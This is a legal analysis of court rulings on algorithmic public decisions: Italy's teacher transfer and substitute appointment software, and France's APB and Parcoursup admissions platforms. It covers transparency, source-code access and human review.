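The judges in 8472/2019 distinguished the earlier cases by saying that those claimants had proved specific breaches of the law, while the new ones were attacking the method as a whole. But the earlier ruling, 2270/2019, was less definite about the breaches. Law 107 required the ministry to work through each teacher's provinces in order of preference, and the judges wrote only that the results "appeared" to conflict with this. They also held that the impossibility of understanding how the ministry assigned the posts was "in itself" enough to invalidate the procedure. The ruling of December 2019 repeats that sentence almost word for word, but by then the case against the algorithm rested on that ground alone.

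The Consiglio di Stato found that the ministry had assumed that whatever the program did was lawful, when it should have proved this and explained it in technical terms. At a minimum, the ministry had to set out the instructions it had given and how the program worked, as far as anyone could reconstruct this. The teacher therefore did not need to find the faulty line of code.

Molise Tabloid reported that Gilda's engineers had examined the source code after the 2017 ruling and still could not fully check how the program had moved teachers. If the claimants had needed to locate the error, the ministry would have benefited from its own poor documentation.

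The qualification about reconstruction is awkward because a ministry may honestly be unable to explain an old program whose authors have left. The judges did not deal with that situation, but they treated an incomprehensible method as invalid, so it would be odd for a court to accept that excuse.

A ministry can therefore also lose without anyone proving that a single teacher is in the wrong place. The judges treated the ministry's later compliance with TAR Lazio's ruling, which had satisfied the claimants, as indirect support for their conclusion. This is weak evidence, because a ministry with vacancies and a court order can satisfy people whether or not it originally placed them correctly.

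### Does a person have to be able to overrule the program?

The judges in 8472/2019 derived three principles from European law, mostly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

- **Knowability:** people have a right to know that an automated process is making decisions about them, and to receive meaningful information about its logic.
- **Non-exclusivity:** where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, a human must be able to check it, confirm it or overturn it.
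- **Non-discrimination:** the authority must correct inaccurate data and prevent discriminatory effects, for example on grounds of ethnic origin, health or trade union membership. This applies even if the algorithm is knowable and a human is involved.

Non-exclusivity is the hardest principle to justify from the text the judges cited. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions, but it has exceptions, including one for decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The judges mentioned none of these exceptions, so their principle is broader than the article supports. The GDPR also applied only from May 2018, almost two years after the disputed transfers.

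The principle also seems to conflict with a passage a few pages earlier, where the same judges repeated that authorities should be encouraged to let a computer take the final decision in cases like this one. The two passages are compatible if an official must be able to step in but need not approve every placement. However, the judges did not say that this was what they meant. They also did not examine whether anyone had checked the 2016 transfers, so it is hard to tell how much checking would have been enough.

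A better argument for the principle does not depend on Article 22. Italian law gives a particular public body the power to assign teachers, and that body has to answer for the decision. It can hardly do so if it cannot verify what the program did. The judges made this argument too, and Primerano lists the body's ability to verify the result among the minimum safeguards for any algorithm used to exercise public power.

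He is less confident that human checking will achieve much in practice, since officials tend to defer to the output of an automated system. He would therefore like people to be able to argue about the algorithm while the authority is still designing it. His argument is particularly persuasive for matching systems, because an official who has only Ada's file cannot tell whether Ada is in the right post, and overturning the result may displace someone else.

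### Was there a legal basis for automating the decision?

Galetta and Pinotti object on different grounds. Law 241 now requires authorities to work with computers, and authorities have some freedom to organise their own work. Galetta and Pinotti think this lets authorities automate steps within a procedure, such as collecting documents, but not the final decision. If they are right, the Consiglio di Stato was encouraging something parliament had not authorised. German law, by contrast, allows fully automated administrative acts only where a statute permits them and the authority has no discretion.

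Primerano replies that a specific statute would be necessary only if the technology replaced the authority. In his view, an algorithm automates the use of a power that the authority still holds. This seems reasonable for teacher transfers, where people negotiate the rules and the computer applies them. It is less convincing the more discretion the rules leave to the program.

The Consiglio di Stato has not limited algorithms to decisions that simply apply fixed rules. TAR Lazio had left the question open in 2017, noting that most legal scholars thought discretion incompatible with electronic decisions. In ruling 8472/2019, the Consiglio di Stato saw no reason in principle for such a limit. According to Primerano, it went further in ruling 881/2020 and accepted that an authority can exercise its discretion in advance, when it designs the algorithm. He also cites a February 2026 TAR Lazio ruling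 that an authority still cannot delegate a decision completely to an automated system, especially a decision that requires evaluation.

Ferrara (2019), in *Il giudice amministrativo e gli algoritmi*, compared the Consiglio di Stato's judgment 2270/2019 with TAR Lazio's hostile approach and thought they conflicted less than they appeared to. Both courts were looking for the point at which a human exercises discretion, and the Consiglio di Stato found it in the design of the software. Ferrara may be right about the theory, but the difference was considerable for a ministry. It could defend an automated procedure under the Consiglio di Stato's approach by explaining it properly, whereas no explanation would have helped under TAR Lazio's.

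The Consiglio di Stato made its rulings harder to apply by discussing technology that the cases did not involve. Galetta and Pinotti describe the teacher software as a set of if/then rules fixed in advance. Yet the judges mentioned deep learning in ruling 2270/2019, and in ruling 8472/2019 they discussed predictive models and cited *Loomis*, an American case about a risk score in criminal sentencing. They said much less about what would count as an adequate explanation of a matching rule.

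### Suppliers' secrets

In judgment 8472/2019, the Consiglio di Stato also dismissed suppliers' claims of confidentiality. The judges reasoned that a company that supplies software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. They repeated this in judgment 881/2020.

In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence by Public Administration* (2020), Bravo thinks this ignores what the company agreed to. Italy's Digital Administration Code requires authorities to acquire ownership of software they commission, unless this would be too expensive, but it also lets them license someone else's product. An authority that chooses a licence may save money because the supplier keeps the code secret. In Bravo's view, a court should not then treat the authority as if it had bought the right to disclose the code.

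Bravo adds that the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property, so any restriction must be based in legislation and proportionate. He compares a competition case from 2004, in which the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to give rivals the information they needed to make their products work with Windows, but not the source code. He suggests that public bodies could likewise achieve transparency by less drastic means.

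The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft's rivals wanted their programs to communicate with Windows, and could test whether the information was good enough by trying it. A teacher wants to know whether the ministry's program contains a mistake and, as TAR Lazio pointed out in 2017, she cannot learn that from a description written by the company that may have made the mistake. Still, Bravo has a fair point about contracts. The court had simply presumed that HPE kept no economic rights in the software, because neither HPE nor the ministry had claimed otherwise.

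The courts faced an objection from a supplier in a dispute about the recruitment of head teachers. In ruling 7333/2019, the court recognised a right of access to the source code of the software that had run the written tests (*Sì al diritto di accesso all'algoritmo di calcolo del software*, TAR Lazio, 2019). Cineca, a consortium of Italian universities, owned the rights to the software. In January 2020 the Consiglio di Stato sent the case back because Cineca was entitled to take part in it.

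TAR Lazio again ruled in favour of access that summer, in ruling 7526/2020, although Cineca opposed it. According to Bravo, the judges inferred from the Digital Administration Code that parliament preferred full transparency, with exceptions for matters such as public security, defence and elections. He objects that the Code's rules on buying software would have supported the opposite conclusion if the judges had applied them to the actual purchase. The supplier gained a right to be heard, but its ownership of the software code did not prevent access.

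Courts can also order the disclosure of only part of the code. Bravo cites a 2019 ruling in which a court in Catania, Sicily, did this for software used to file applications for business subsidies. Partial disclosure could protect a supplier's unrelated work, provided that the authority does not decide alone which part is relevant.

### The principles in legislation

Parliament and the government have since written much of this case law into legislation, although not for teachers in particular.

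Article 30 of the 2023 public contracts code, which covers automation in public procurement, adopts the three principles from ruling 8472/2019 and defines non-exclusivity in nearly the same words. It also partly addresses Bravo's concern. Authorities that buy or develop automated tools must ensure that the source code and documentation are available, so suppliers know about the requirement before they sign. Authorities must also publish a list of the tools they use. Bidders for public contracts can therefore rely on a written provision, while teachers still have to cite court rulings.

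Article 14 of Italy's AI law, Law 132 of 2025, covers public administration more widely. Public bodies that use AI must ensure that the people affected can find out how it works and trace its use. The AI may only support the decision, and a person remains solely responsible for it.

But this law borrows its definition of AI from the EU's AI Act, which covers systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. Primerano warns against assuming that every automated decision involves such a system. The 2016 transfer program only applied fixed rules, so it would probably fall outside the definition. Teachers affected by such a program still have to rely on Law 241 and administrative court rulings. The courts were applying the same safeguards as recently as July 2026.

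The rule for AI is therefore stricter than the rule for fixed-rule software. An AI system may only assist an official, but under judgment 2270/2019 a ministry can let a fixed-rule program decide a teacher's placement, as long as the ministry can explain how the program reached its decision.

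## Why did Italy's published rule for substitute teachers still end in court?

Italy's education ministry also uses a fixed-rule program to appoint substitute teachers. The ministry published the rule in an ordinance, but many teachers still sued, and judges around the country disagreed about what two sentences in the ordinance meant.

AlgorithmWatch's *The algorithm that blew up Italy's school system* reports that one in five of Italy's 907,929 teachers had a short-term contract in 2020/21, up from one in nine in 2015. Many of these substitutes are hired for a whole school year, not just to cover for sick colleagues, so a teacher who misses out one year may have no salary until the next.

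### How the provincial rankings fill posts

Each province ranks its substitute teachers separately for each subject and type of post. The ministry set up these rankings, called GPS (*Graduatorie Provinciali per le Supplenze*), in July 2020. Provincial school offices first go through an older set of rankings, then use the GPS to fill posts that last all year or until lessons end in June.

A teacher applies twice. In the first application she declares her qualifications and past service. The computer proposes a score, and the offices check it. In the second she has to list the posts she would accept, by school or by area, before she knows which ones are free. AetnaNet's *Supplenze scuola 2026/27, la grande macchina delle nomine è partita* (2026), a guide from a Sicilian schools website, gives the limit as 150 preferences.

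The program then fills the free posts in ranking order, by serial dictatorship. AlgorithmWatch describes something closer to deferred acceptance, with provisional appointments. The two procedures give the same result when there is only one ranking, so a teacher could not tell from her appointment which one the program uses.

Assignment always takes more than one round, because posts keep opening when teachers turn down appointments or fail to show up, or when schools' staffing changes. The program includes vacancies that arise up to 31 December. A teacher who lists a post accepts it in advance. If she is assigned that post and refuses it, she cannot get a post from any ranking for the rest of the school year.

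### The teacher ranked tenth

Suppose Irene is 10th in her province's ranking and lists only school X. In the first round, the only free post is at school Y. Luca, who is 25th, gets it because everyone ranked between him and Irene has also left out Y. In the second round, a post opens at X, and both Irene and Marta, who is 31st, want it.

| Round | Free post | On the ministry's reading | On Irene's reading |
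|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | Luca (25th) | Luca (25th) |
| 2 | X | The search resumes at 26th place, and Marta (31st) gets the post | The search goes back to teachers without a post, and Irene (10th) gets it |

On the ministry's reading, Irene has justified envy of Marta. She is also worse off for having a good score, because if she had ranked 28th, her turn would not have come in the first round and she would have got X ahead of Marta. UIL Scuola RUA's *GPS*, a leaflet from a teachers' union, reports that a judge in Ivrea, near Turin, called the ministry's system "paradoxical" and upheld a teacher's claim.

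### Two ambiguous sentences

Both sentences are in article 12 of the ministry's ordinance 112 of 2022, which made the appointments fully computerised.

Under paragraph 4, a teacher who doesn't submit the second application gives up all the posts for that year. One who leaves out some schools gives up only those schools, because the ordinance limits the loss to "the preferences not expressed". The paragraph's last sentence adds that "it follows" that she gets no post that school year from the rankings in which her turn has come.

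Paragraph 10 deals with posts that open later. They go to teachers ranked below "the last of the candidates treated by the procedure".

The ministry thought this was enough to exclude Irene. In its view, she was out for the year because her turn came in the first round and she got nothing. Luca was the last candidate treated, so the next search started just below him. Irene would answer that the last sentence of paragraph 4 only states the consequence of giving up Y, and that she never gave up X.

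Judges can argue for years about what such a sentence means, but a program needs a specific place to start the second round, and the ministry's program started at 26th place. It seems to have done what the ministry wanted, so if the result was wrong, the mistake was in the ministry's interpretation of its own ordinance. Many people have nevertheless called this a malfunction. In a case before the Tribunale di Roma (2023), a teacher complained of a kind of error by the algorithm after a later vacancy went to a colleague with a much lower score. Alberti, in *Il procedimento di reclutamento algoritmico*, also calls it a malfunction, although she acknowledges that the wording of paragraph 10 could justify what the program did.

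### The ministry's case

The ministry argued that excluding teachers like Irene kept appointments quick and cheap. TAR Lazio had accepted a similar argument in ruling 124 of 3 January 2024. The judges thought that without the exclusion, everyone would start by asking only for the most "seductive" schools. The offices would then have to hold repeated rounds, and some teachers would get several chances to choose while others got one. In April 2024 the same court added that the rule reasonably encouraged teachers to also list their second-best options.

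The ministry could also have cited the procedure it had replaced. Before computerisation, an office called teachers in order of rank, and they chose from the free posts. Alberti writes that a teacher who attended and chose nothing was excluded from later calls. Irene would also have been excluded if she had turned down Y in person.

Under the earlier rules, a teacher would have known which jobs she was turning down. Under the 2022 ordinance, she had to decide before the vacancies were published. A judge in Turin compared this to a contract that depends on chance, because a teacher who had not listed every school would get a job only if one of her choices happened to have a vacancy.

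Listing every school was also risky. A teacher with small children might list a school two hours away to protect her place in the ranking, and then be unable to take the job when she got it. If she refused it, she would be excluded for the year anyway.

### Disagreement between the courts

The tribunal in Turin and the appeal court in Catanzaro found the procedure unlawful. The tribunals in Venice and Asti and the appeal courts in Messina and Rome thought it a reasonable way to run appointments efficiently. The appeal court in Naples took a position in between and blamed the ministry's interpretation, which treated leaving out a school as refusing a job.

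In October 2025 the appeal court in L'Aquila had to decide the case of a teacher from the province of Chieti who had received no post for 2022/23, while posts that opened in the next round at schools on her list went to teachers with lower scores. She had won at first instance, but the school year was over by then, so the tribunal could not give her the post and awarded damages based on the ranking points she would have earned. The ministry appealed. The judges in L'Aquila leaned towards the ministry, but before deciding they put the question of law to Italy's highest civil court, using a procedure open to lower courts.

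### Ruling 18156 of 2026

The Corte di Cassazione (2026) ruled against the ministry on 5 June 2026. It held that a teacher who leaves a school off her list gives up only that school. If the only schools free when her turn comes are ones she left out, she gets no post in that round. She can still get a school on her list that becomes free later, according to her place in the ranking.

The judges relied first on paragraph 4, which says twice that the teacher gives up only what she did not list. The ministry had treated her as renouncing something she had asked for. This part of the ruling is convincing.

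The judges found paragraph 10 harder to interpret. They decided that a candidate counts as "treated" only if the procedure gives her a post, so Irene had never been treated. But Luca had been, and Irene is not ranked below him. The judges therefore applied the sentence to each school separately. Nobody has yet received a post at X, so the search for X starts at the top of the ranking, among teachers who still have no post. If a second post opens at Y, the search starts from Luca's position. In effect, the court wanted a separate starting point for each school, whereas the ministry's program kept one for the whole ranking.

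The ordinance does not mention separate searches, and the ministry's reading of paragraph 10 is arguably closer to the wording. But the judges said they would have refused to apply the rule if its wording had not allowed their interpretation, because it would then have conflicted with the 1999 law that requires appointments by ranking and with the constitutional principles of reasonableness and merit.

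They also rejected the argument about speed. An official with a paper list might have had to call dozens of people back, but the ministry had computerised the procedure. In any round, the program could easily search again from the top of the list and find the highest-ranked teacher without a post who had asked for a given school.

This is a better reply to the ministry than to TAR Lazio, which was worried about how teachers would fill in their lists. If many teachers ask only for popular schools, other posts stay empty after the first round, however fast the program runs. The Corte di Cassazione said that TAR Lazio's ruling 124/2024 concerned only the schools a teacher had left out, and so did not contradict the Cassazione's own ruling. That reading seems generous, because the passage Alberti quotes from the TAR Lazio ruling defends a system in which teachers do not get repeated chances.

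The ruling formally concerns the 2022 ordinance, which covered two school years. Ordinance 88 of May 2024 repeated the mechanism almost word for word for the next two years, so teachers who lost a post in any of the four years now have a strong argument.

### Luca can still be overtaken

The court's interpretation protects teachers without a post. Luca already has one, and under paragraph 10 the office does not redo an appointment it has made. Suppose he preferred X all along and listed Y second. If Irene has meanwhile found other work and no longer wants X, the post goes to Marta, who ranks six places below Luca, while he stays at Y.

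Lower-ranked colleagues overtook the phase B teachers in the same way in 2015, and the Consiglio di Stato treated that year's hiring plan as one procedure. The Corte di Cassazione also described the GPS appointments as one procedure with several rounds, but it accepted that a teacher who has a post drops out of the later rounds. One difference is that phase B candidates had to list every province, whereas Luca chose to list Y.

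However, this means he might have done better to leave it out. A teacher who truthfully lists X and Y may get Y at once and be stuck there, while one who lists only X can wait for X. Under the ministry's interpretation, waiting was usually a bad idea because she could lose the whole year. Under the court's interpretation, waiting is more attractive, especially for people who can afford a few weeks without pay. So the procedure is not strategy-proof over several rounds, and TAR Lazio had a point about incentives.

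The ministry could fix this by letting teachers like Luca move up when a better post opens. But each move would open another vacancy, and a class could lose its teacher in October. It seems reasonable to accept some unfairness to Luca to avoid that disruption. The same reasoning doesn't justify excluding Irene, since she has no class to leave.

### The new ordinance and the autumn of 2026

The ministry had changed the rule before it lost the case. Ordinance 27 of 16 February 2026 gives later vacancies to teachers in the ranking who have not received a post on the basis of their preferences. The court found this entirely consistent with its own interpretation. It also noted that the ministry's first GPS ordinance, in 2020, contained much the same rule, so the exclusion was in force only from 2022 to 2025.

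The change was already in the draft that the education ministry's advisory council (CSPI, 2025) considered in December. The council welcomed the change as significant and called it *ripescaggio*, or fishing back out. The court in L'Aquila had referred its question two months earlier, but the ministry may have been planning the change anyway.

The 2026/27 appointments were the first under the new wording. In a press release reproduced by Oliva (2026) in *Scuola, al via l’Anno Scolastico 2026/2027*, the ministry said it had filled nearly all the substitute posts, about 118,000, by 31 August. It said it had also kept 55,814 substitute support teachers in their posts at the request of pupils' families, almost 10,000 more than the year before.

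These numbers suggest that teachers did not hold out for popular schools on the scale TAR Lazio feared, but the evidence is weak because the release gives no figure for substitute posts filled by the same date in 2025. The numbers also don't show whether the right teachers got the posts, since the ministry's interpretation would have filled X too, but with Marta.

The rule matters most in the later rounds. AetnaNet's *Supplenze docenti 2026/27* (2026) reports that these were under way by 10 September and that offices could now reconsider teachers left without a post in the first round. When a ranking runs out, the remaining posts go back to the schools, which use their own rankings and then public calls for applicants. Clearer wording could not have prevented every kind of mistake. On 14 September, La Tecnica della Scuola's *Bollettini GPS* reported several anomalies in the appointment lists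 that the offices would have to correct.

### Which court should hear the case?

Teachers also had to work out where to sue. *The Legal Qualification of Decision-Making Software in the Management of Employment Relationships* (Marongiu, 2023) discusses TAR Lazio's ruling 8384 of 16 May 2023. A substitute teacher had been sent to a much less desirable place than others she had asked for. She challenged the ministerial order and the algorithm, which she said was not transparent. The judges declined to decide the case because, in their view, the ministry was acting as a private employer when it assigned substitutes. Its software was therefore an employer's act, and the dispute had to go to the labour judge.

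This is hard to reconcile with ruling 2270/2019, in which the Consiglio di Stato treated the ministry's software as an administrative act. Marongiu thinks a distinction from a 2017 ruling of the Corte di Cassazione may reconcile the two. Under that distinction, someone who wants a general rule annulled goes to the administrative court, while someone who objects to its effect on her own rights goes to the ordinary court. But the teacher had challenged the algorithm as a whole, and TAR Lazio, an administrative court, still declined to hear her case. Less than eight months later, it ruled on the GPS mechanism in ruling 124/2024.

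A labour judge can refuse to apply an unlawful ordinance in one teacher's case but cannot annul it for everyone. The ministry could therefore lose in Turin in 2023, keep using the same rule in every other province, and issue it again in 2024. An administrative court could have struck the rule down for the whole country, but the one that considered it thought it was lawful.

Teachers who go to a labour judge may still get the safeguards that administrative courts apply. In March 2025 the labour section of the Cuneo tribunal applied much the same requirements to the GPS program.

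### Could an official have put it right?

Italian law makes a named official responsible for each administrative procedure, even an automated one. The provincial office must still check scores and can correct them. Alberti argues that the official must also override the program's result when it is unreasonable, whether or not the teacher asks. She would let teachers comment on a proposed appointment before it becomes final.

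Courts have disagreed about whether the automated procedure needs human checks. A Rome judge found in 2023 that a teacher had missed a post because the school administration had not made the necessary checks. The appeal court in Milan said in 2024 that such checks were part of an office's ordinary work and need not slow it down. But the appeal court in Rome held that the automated procedure left the offices no discretion, and TAR Lazio saw no need for a human role in a procedure it considered clear and transparent.

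Alberti's proposal would work well for an error in someone's score, because the official can check the score against the file. It would help Irene less. If she had objected in time, the official would have looked up the ministry's interpretation and told her that the program had followed it. A bolder official might have given her X, but then teachers in Chieti and in the next province would have been under different rules. The principle of non-exclusivity allows a human to overturn the result, but it doesn't establish which interpretation is correct.

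### Would the source code have helped?

The ministry appears not to have disclosed the whole program. Gilda, the union that won access to the transfer software in 2017, also asked for the GPS software. AlgorithmWatch reports that the ministry left out the part needed for a technical analysis, and that the union went back to TAR Lazio. In July 2023 the union was still asking the ministry for the algorithm's criteria and the phases in which it processed applications, according to a report of a meeting between the union and the ministry (Gilda, 2023).

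Irene could find out what had happened to her without seeing the code, because the ordinance required each office to publish the vacancies together with the appointments. She could see that X had opened and that Marta had got it. A programmer could have shown her the instruction that restarts the search at 26th place, but the ministry openly defended that instruction in court, and the judges had to decide whether the ordinance allowed it. They decided by reading article 12 and did not examine any code in the ruling.

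The ministry could have avoided much of this by publishing an example like Irene's in 2022, before teachers filled in their lists. Teachers would then have known the risk of leaving out a school, and anyone who thought the rule unlawful could have challenged it before the appointments began.

The code might have been much more useful for other complaints. In 2022 some teachers had overtaken others from a higher band of the rankings, and at the July 2023 meeting the ministry promised that this would not happen again. The overtaking looks more like a programming or data error, and an expert with the full program and the data could probably have traced it. A Gilda official also told AlgorithmWatch that parameters differed between regions, which an expert could confirm or refute from the code and its settings.

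Teachers who get a part-time post and want extra hours to complete it may list a whole municipality instead of naming schools. At that meeting, the union asked whether the program would then search for hours in every school there or only in those the teacher had named. The ministry's officials did not know and said they would have to find out.

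## What can applicants find out about France's admissions platform?

From 2011 to 2017, France placed school leavers in higher education through a national platform called APB (*Admission post-bac*). Schools ranked the applicants to their selective courses, such as the classes that prepare students for the *grandes écoles*, and APB used those rankings unchanged. Most university degrees are open to anyone who has passed the *baccalauréat*, the school-leaving exam, and a university may sort applicants only when it has more applicants than places. APB ranked the applicants to these degrees itself.

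The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire, Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), an official commentary on a ruling discussed below, describes APB's ranking rule. APB ranked applicants first by education district, then by how high they had put the course on their preference list, and then by family situation. It broke any remaining ties with a random number.

Under the second criterion, as under Boston's old school assignment rule, an applicant who honestly ranked a popular course first could lose her safer second choice as well. A pupil who knew exactly how the algorithm worked could plan around this, but the ministry had not published the algorithm.

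In 2016 a pupils' association, Droits des lycéens, asked for the source code. CADA, the commission that advises on access to public documents, considered source code an administrative document. That October the ministry sent the association part of the program, printed on paper. A law passed the same month confirmed CADA's view for public bodies in general.

CNIL, the data protection authority, gave the ministry formal notice in August 2017 to bring APB within the law. French law did not then allow a computer alone to make this kind of decision, as APB had done for non-selective courses. CNIL also objected that the ministry answered complaints with a standard letter, which cited the large number of applications and the criteria in the law but did not mention the algorithm.

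The lotteries also got a lot of press coverage. In December 2017 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled the ministry's instructions for that year's admissions. It accepted lotteries only as an exceptional way to separate a limited number of applicants, because the law gave a closed list of criteria.

### How Parcoursup makes its offers

In March 2018 Parliament replaced APB with a new platform, Parcoursup, and gave the ranking for non-selective degrees to the universities. The process has four steps:

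1. An applicant chooses up to ten courses, without putting them in order.
2. Each course examines its applicants' files and ranks them. A selective course can also refuse people, while a non-selective one can only admit them or put them on a waiting list.
3. A central algorithm turns each course's ranking into a call order, which is the order in which offers go out. It adjusts the ranking for quotas as it does so.
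4. The platform sends out offers. When someone declines, the next person in the call order gets an offer.

This is roughly deferred acceptance with the roles reversed. Courses make offers to applicants, and each applicant keeps the best offer she has had so far. But applicants compare the offers themselves, over several weeks, because the platform doesn't have their preferences at the start.

The quotas set a minimum share of scholarship holders and, for some courses, a maximum share of applicants from outside the district. Suppose a course has four places and must make at least a quarter of its offers to scholarship holders. Its committee ranks Hugo, Louise, Jules, Manon and Nadia in that order, and only Nadia has a scholarship. The first four offers go to Hugo, Louise, Jules and Nadia. Manon goes on the waiting list and gets an offer if, for example, Hugo declines his.

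*8e rapport annuel au Parlement* (Roussel, Blaise and colleagues, 2026), the annual report of the platform's ethics committee, estimates that in 2025 these quotas got 17,000 scholarship holders into courses that would probably not have made them an offer otherwise.

It is less clear how well the quotas work. RTL's *Parcoursup* (2026) reports that a note from the Institut des politiques publiques, a research institute, found that some courses miss their quotas while some candidates get "excessive priority". The researchers suggest adjusting priorities as offers go out and replies come in. But according to Roussel and colleagues, the algorithm already changes the order before each new round of offers to keep the proportion right. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but a programmer could probably settle the matter by reading the central source code, which is public.

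An applicant's chances also depend on how many offers a course makes at once. A course with 100 places can normally send 120 offers on the first day, because some people will decline, and it can ask permission to send 150. Some popular courses never overbook because they are sure they will fill up. They can still end with empty places, because many applicants have given up by the time the course reaches them on the list.

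In 2025 the ministry tried to speed up offers. According to an official booklet, Parcoursup (2025), applicants still on waiting lists had to rank those choices between 6 and 10 June. If an applicant then got an offer from her second choice, the platform cancelled everything she had ranked lower. Offers didn't come any faster, partly because the ministry had reset all overbooking to zero on 6 June and many courses never turned it back on. An applicant may therefore have waited longer because of a setting, even though the algorithm and her ranking hadn't changed.

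### What the published code leaves out

The 2018 law requires the ministry to release the platform's source code, a summary of its specifications and a description of the algorithm. The ministry published this information on 21 May 2018. Gilda's engineers never got the specifications of the Italian transfer program, so in theory a French applicant is much better off.

With these documents, Manon could work out that Nadia got an offer before her because of the quota, since they show how the algorithm applies one. They don't show why the committee ranked Jules third and her fourth. If the committee had reversed that order, she would have had the offer.

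In January 2018 Jacques Grosperrin, who was in charge of the bill in the Senate, predicted that publishing the central code would be of quite limited interest, because the ranking would happen elsewhere. Under APB, one ranking rule covered all non-selective degrees in the country. Parcoursup listed about 14,000 courses in 2025, not counting apprenticeships, and each can set its own ranking rule.

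Roussel and colleagues call the platform's transparency about its algorithm "total". That is fair for the algorithm that sends the offers but not, as they themselves found, for the platform's search engine. The search engine decides which courses a pupil sees first, partly at random when several match her search equally well. The committee has been asking the ministry since 2023 to publish how this works, and the ministry still hasn't done so.

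### Inside a committee's spreadsheet

French critics call the tools that courses use to sort applications "local algorithms". The ministry supplies one, which half of courses used in 2019, according to the ethics committee's January 2020 report. It is a spreadsheet with a row for each applicant. Some columns hold marks from school and the *baccalauréat*, and the course decides how much each one counts. Others hold the assessment that the applicant's teachers wrote for the platform. Another column, which is required, holds the mark that the course's admissions committee gives after reading the file. The committee can raise a mark by hand if it leaves a short comment.

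This is a weighted average with no machine learning, but the weights can decide who gets in. French schools mark out of 20. Suppose Hugo and Louise are well ahead, Nadia is well behind, and the committee has to decide whether to rank Jules or Manon higher.

| | Maths | French | Average with equal weights | Average with maths counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jules | 12 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
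| Manon | 15 | 12 | 13.5 | 14.25 |

With equal weights Jules comes third and gets the offer. If maths counts three times, Manon does.

In its 2020 report, the ethics committee objected to the word "algorithm". It said these were only spreadsheets of the kind juries had used since spreadsheets first appeared, that they produced a provisional order, and that the law still required juries to examine each file. The legal requirement matters a good deal, but the objection to the word is weak. The dictionary definition that the Conseil constitutionnel quotes in its commentary covers any set of rules that solves a problem in a finite number of operations, with or without a computer.

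The spreadsheet's influence depends on how often a committee changes the provisional order. A committee with a few weeks to read 900 files has an obvious reason to keep most of that order.

### A special rule for committees

French law otherwise gives people affected by an algorithm broad rights to information. An authority must tell them that it used one. If they ask, it must explain how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, what data it used and the source of that data, what parameters and weights it applied to their case, and what operations it performed. Most authorities must also publish the rules of their main algorithms online.

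Parliament exempted the local algorithms from these disclosure rules. The 2018 law protects "the secrecy of deliberations" of the teaching staff who examine applications. Under the law, a university counts as having met both duties if applicants know they can ask for the criteria and methods used to examine their application and the academic reasons for the decision.

The government proposed this paragraph, taking the idea from a 2016 ruling in which the Conseil d'État refused access to juries' deliberations and to documents juries had drawn up beforehand.

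Probably not everyone in Parliament understood what the paragraph did. The higher education minister, Frédérique Vidal, told the Senate that the law already provided for publishing "the algorithms", but did not make clear whether she meant the central algorithm or the local ones. Grosperrin had tabled an amendment to make universities disclose how their local algorithms worked. Vidal persuaded him to withdraw it by saying that the government's text already did this. Another senator, Stéphane Piednoir, warned that France was replacing a criticised but national algorithm with rather opaque local ones. A few weeks later the Senate deleted the paragraph while working on another bill, and the Assemblée nationale restored it.

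### UNEF goes to court

UNEF, a national students' union, asked several universities for their local algorithms and the source code. The Université des Antilles refused, and in 2019 the administrative court of Guadeloupe ordered it to hand them over. The judges noted that the secrecy paragraph set aside two specific duties but did not mention the general right of access to administrative documents. They concluded that the paragraph restricted only applicants, so outsiders such as UNEF kept that general right.

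This reading of the text was careful, but the result was strange because a union would have been entitled to more than the applicant whose future was at stake. On 12 June 2019 the Conseil d'État reversed the decision. It held that Parliament had meant to lay down a complete set of rules for these documents. Only applicants could have access, and only to information about the criteria and methods used for their own application. The university could still choose to publish its algorithm.

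The Conseil d'État relied partly on the parliamentary debates, which is awkward given what Vidal had told Grosperrin. But CADA had reached the same conclusion in January 2019, though it regretted having to do so. CADA encouraged universities to publish their local algorithms voluntarily, and said that the information applicants received on request had to be complete enough to be useful.

UNEF had meanwhile lost similar cases against the universities of Réunion and Corsica. It appealed and argued that the secrecy paragraph itself was unconstitutional. In January 2020 the Conseil d'État agreed that this was a serious question and sent it to the Conseil constitutionnel, which decides whether laws comply with the constitution. Café pédagogique (2020), an education news site, wrote that equal access to higher education was at stake because, in its view, Parcoursup had made entry harder for pupils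 with a vocational or technological *baccalauréat*.

### Decision 2020-834 QPC

The union lost most of the case, but it won on the principle that there is a constitutional right of access to administrative documents. The Conseil constitutionnel recognised this right in *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020). It based the right on article 15 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which gives society the right to ask any public official to account for his administration. The Conseil had previously recognised such a right only for public archives.

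Parliament can limit this right if it has a good enough reason and does not go too far. The judges accepted the secrecy of deliberations as such a reason. Parliament had reasoned that when a committee builds its criteria into an algorithm, nobody can separate them from the assessment of each application. Keeping the criteria confidential therefore protected the committee's independence and the authority of its decisions.

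The judges considered what protection applicants had when deciding whether the limit went too far. Universities did not have to use an algorithm, and if they did, they could not base a decision on it alone. The committee and then the head of the institution had to assess each application on its merits. Applicants could also see the general criteria before they applied, and ask for more information after a course rejected them.

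Outsiders had nothing comparable, even after admissions had finished, and the judges thought this disproportionate. They upheld the paragraph on the condition that, once admissions have finished, each institution publishes the criteria it used to examine applications and says how far it used algorithms, while protecting applicants' privacy.

UNEF had also argued that applicants could not challenge a refusal effectively without this information. The judges rejected this argument in a few lines. An applicant who is refused a document or a place can go to court, and the judges held that withholding some documents about the algorithm did not make such an appeal ineffective. They did not explain how Manon could find out that the spreadsheet had counted Jules's marks wrongly.

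In June 2018 the Conseil constitutionnel ruled that an authority can base a decision on an algorithm alone only if it can disclose how the algorithm works. A university can keep its algorithm confidential because people also take part in the decision, however small their part is in practice. In Italy, where a program decided alone, courts ordered the ministry to hand over the code.

In July 2020 the Conseil d'État applied the decision to the Réunion and Corsica cases and ruled against UNEF. The union could read the universities' published reports, but it had no right to their local algorithms or source code. A later ministerial reply in the Assemblée nationale treats the question as settled. It cites an assessment from the same month by two deputies, who thought the new duty to publish a report, together with the general criteria, struck a balance.

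### Is a formula part of a deliberation?

UNEF argued that the secrecy of deliberations could not justify withholding the algorithms. When a committee decides in the autumn to give maths triple weight, it is setting a rule. It cannot be deliberating about any applicant, because it has not yet opened a file.

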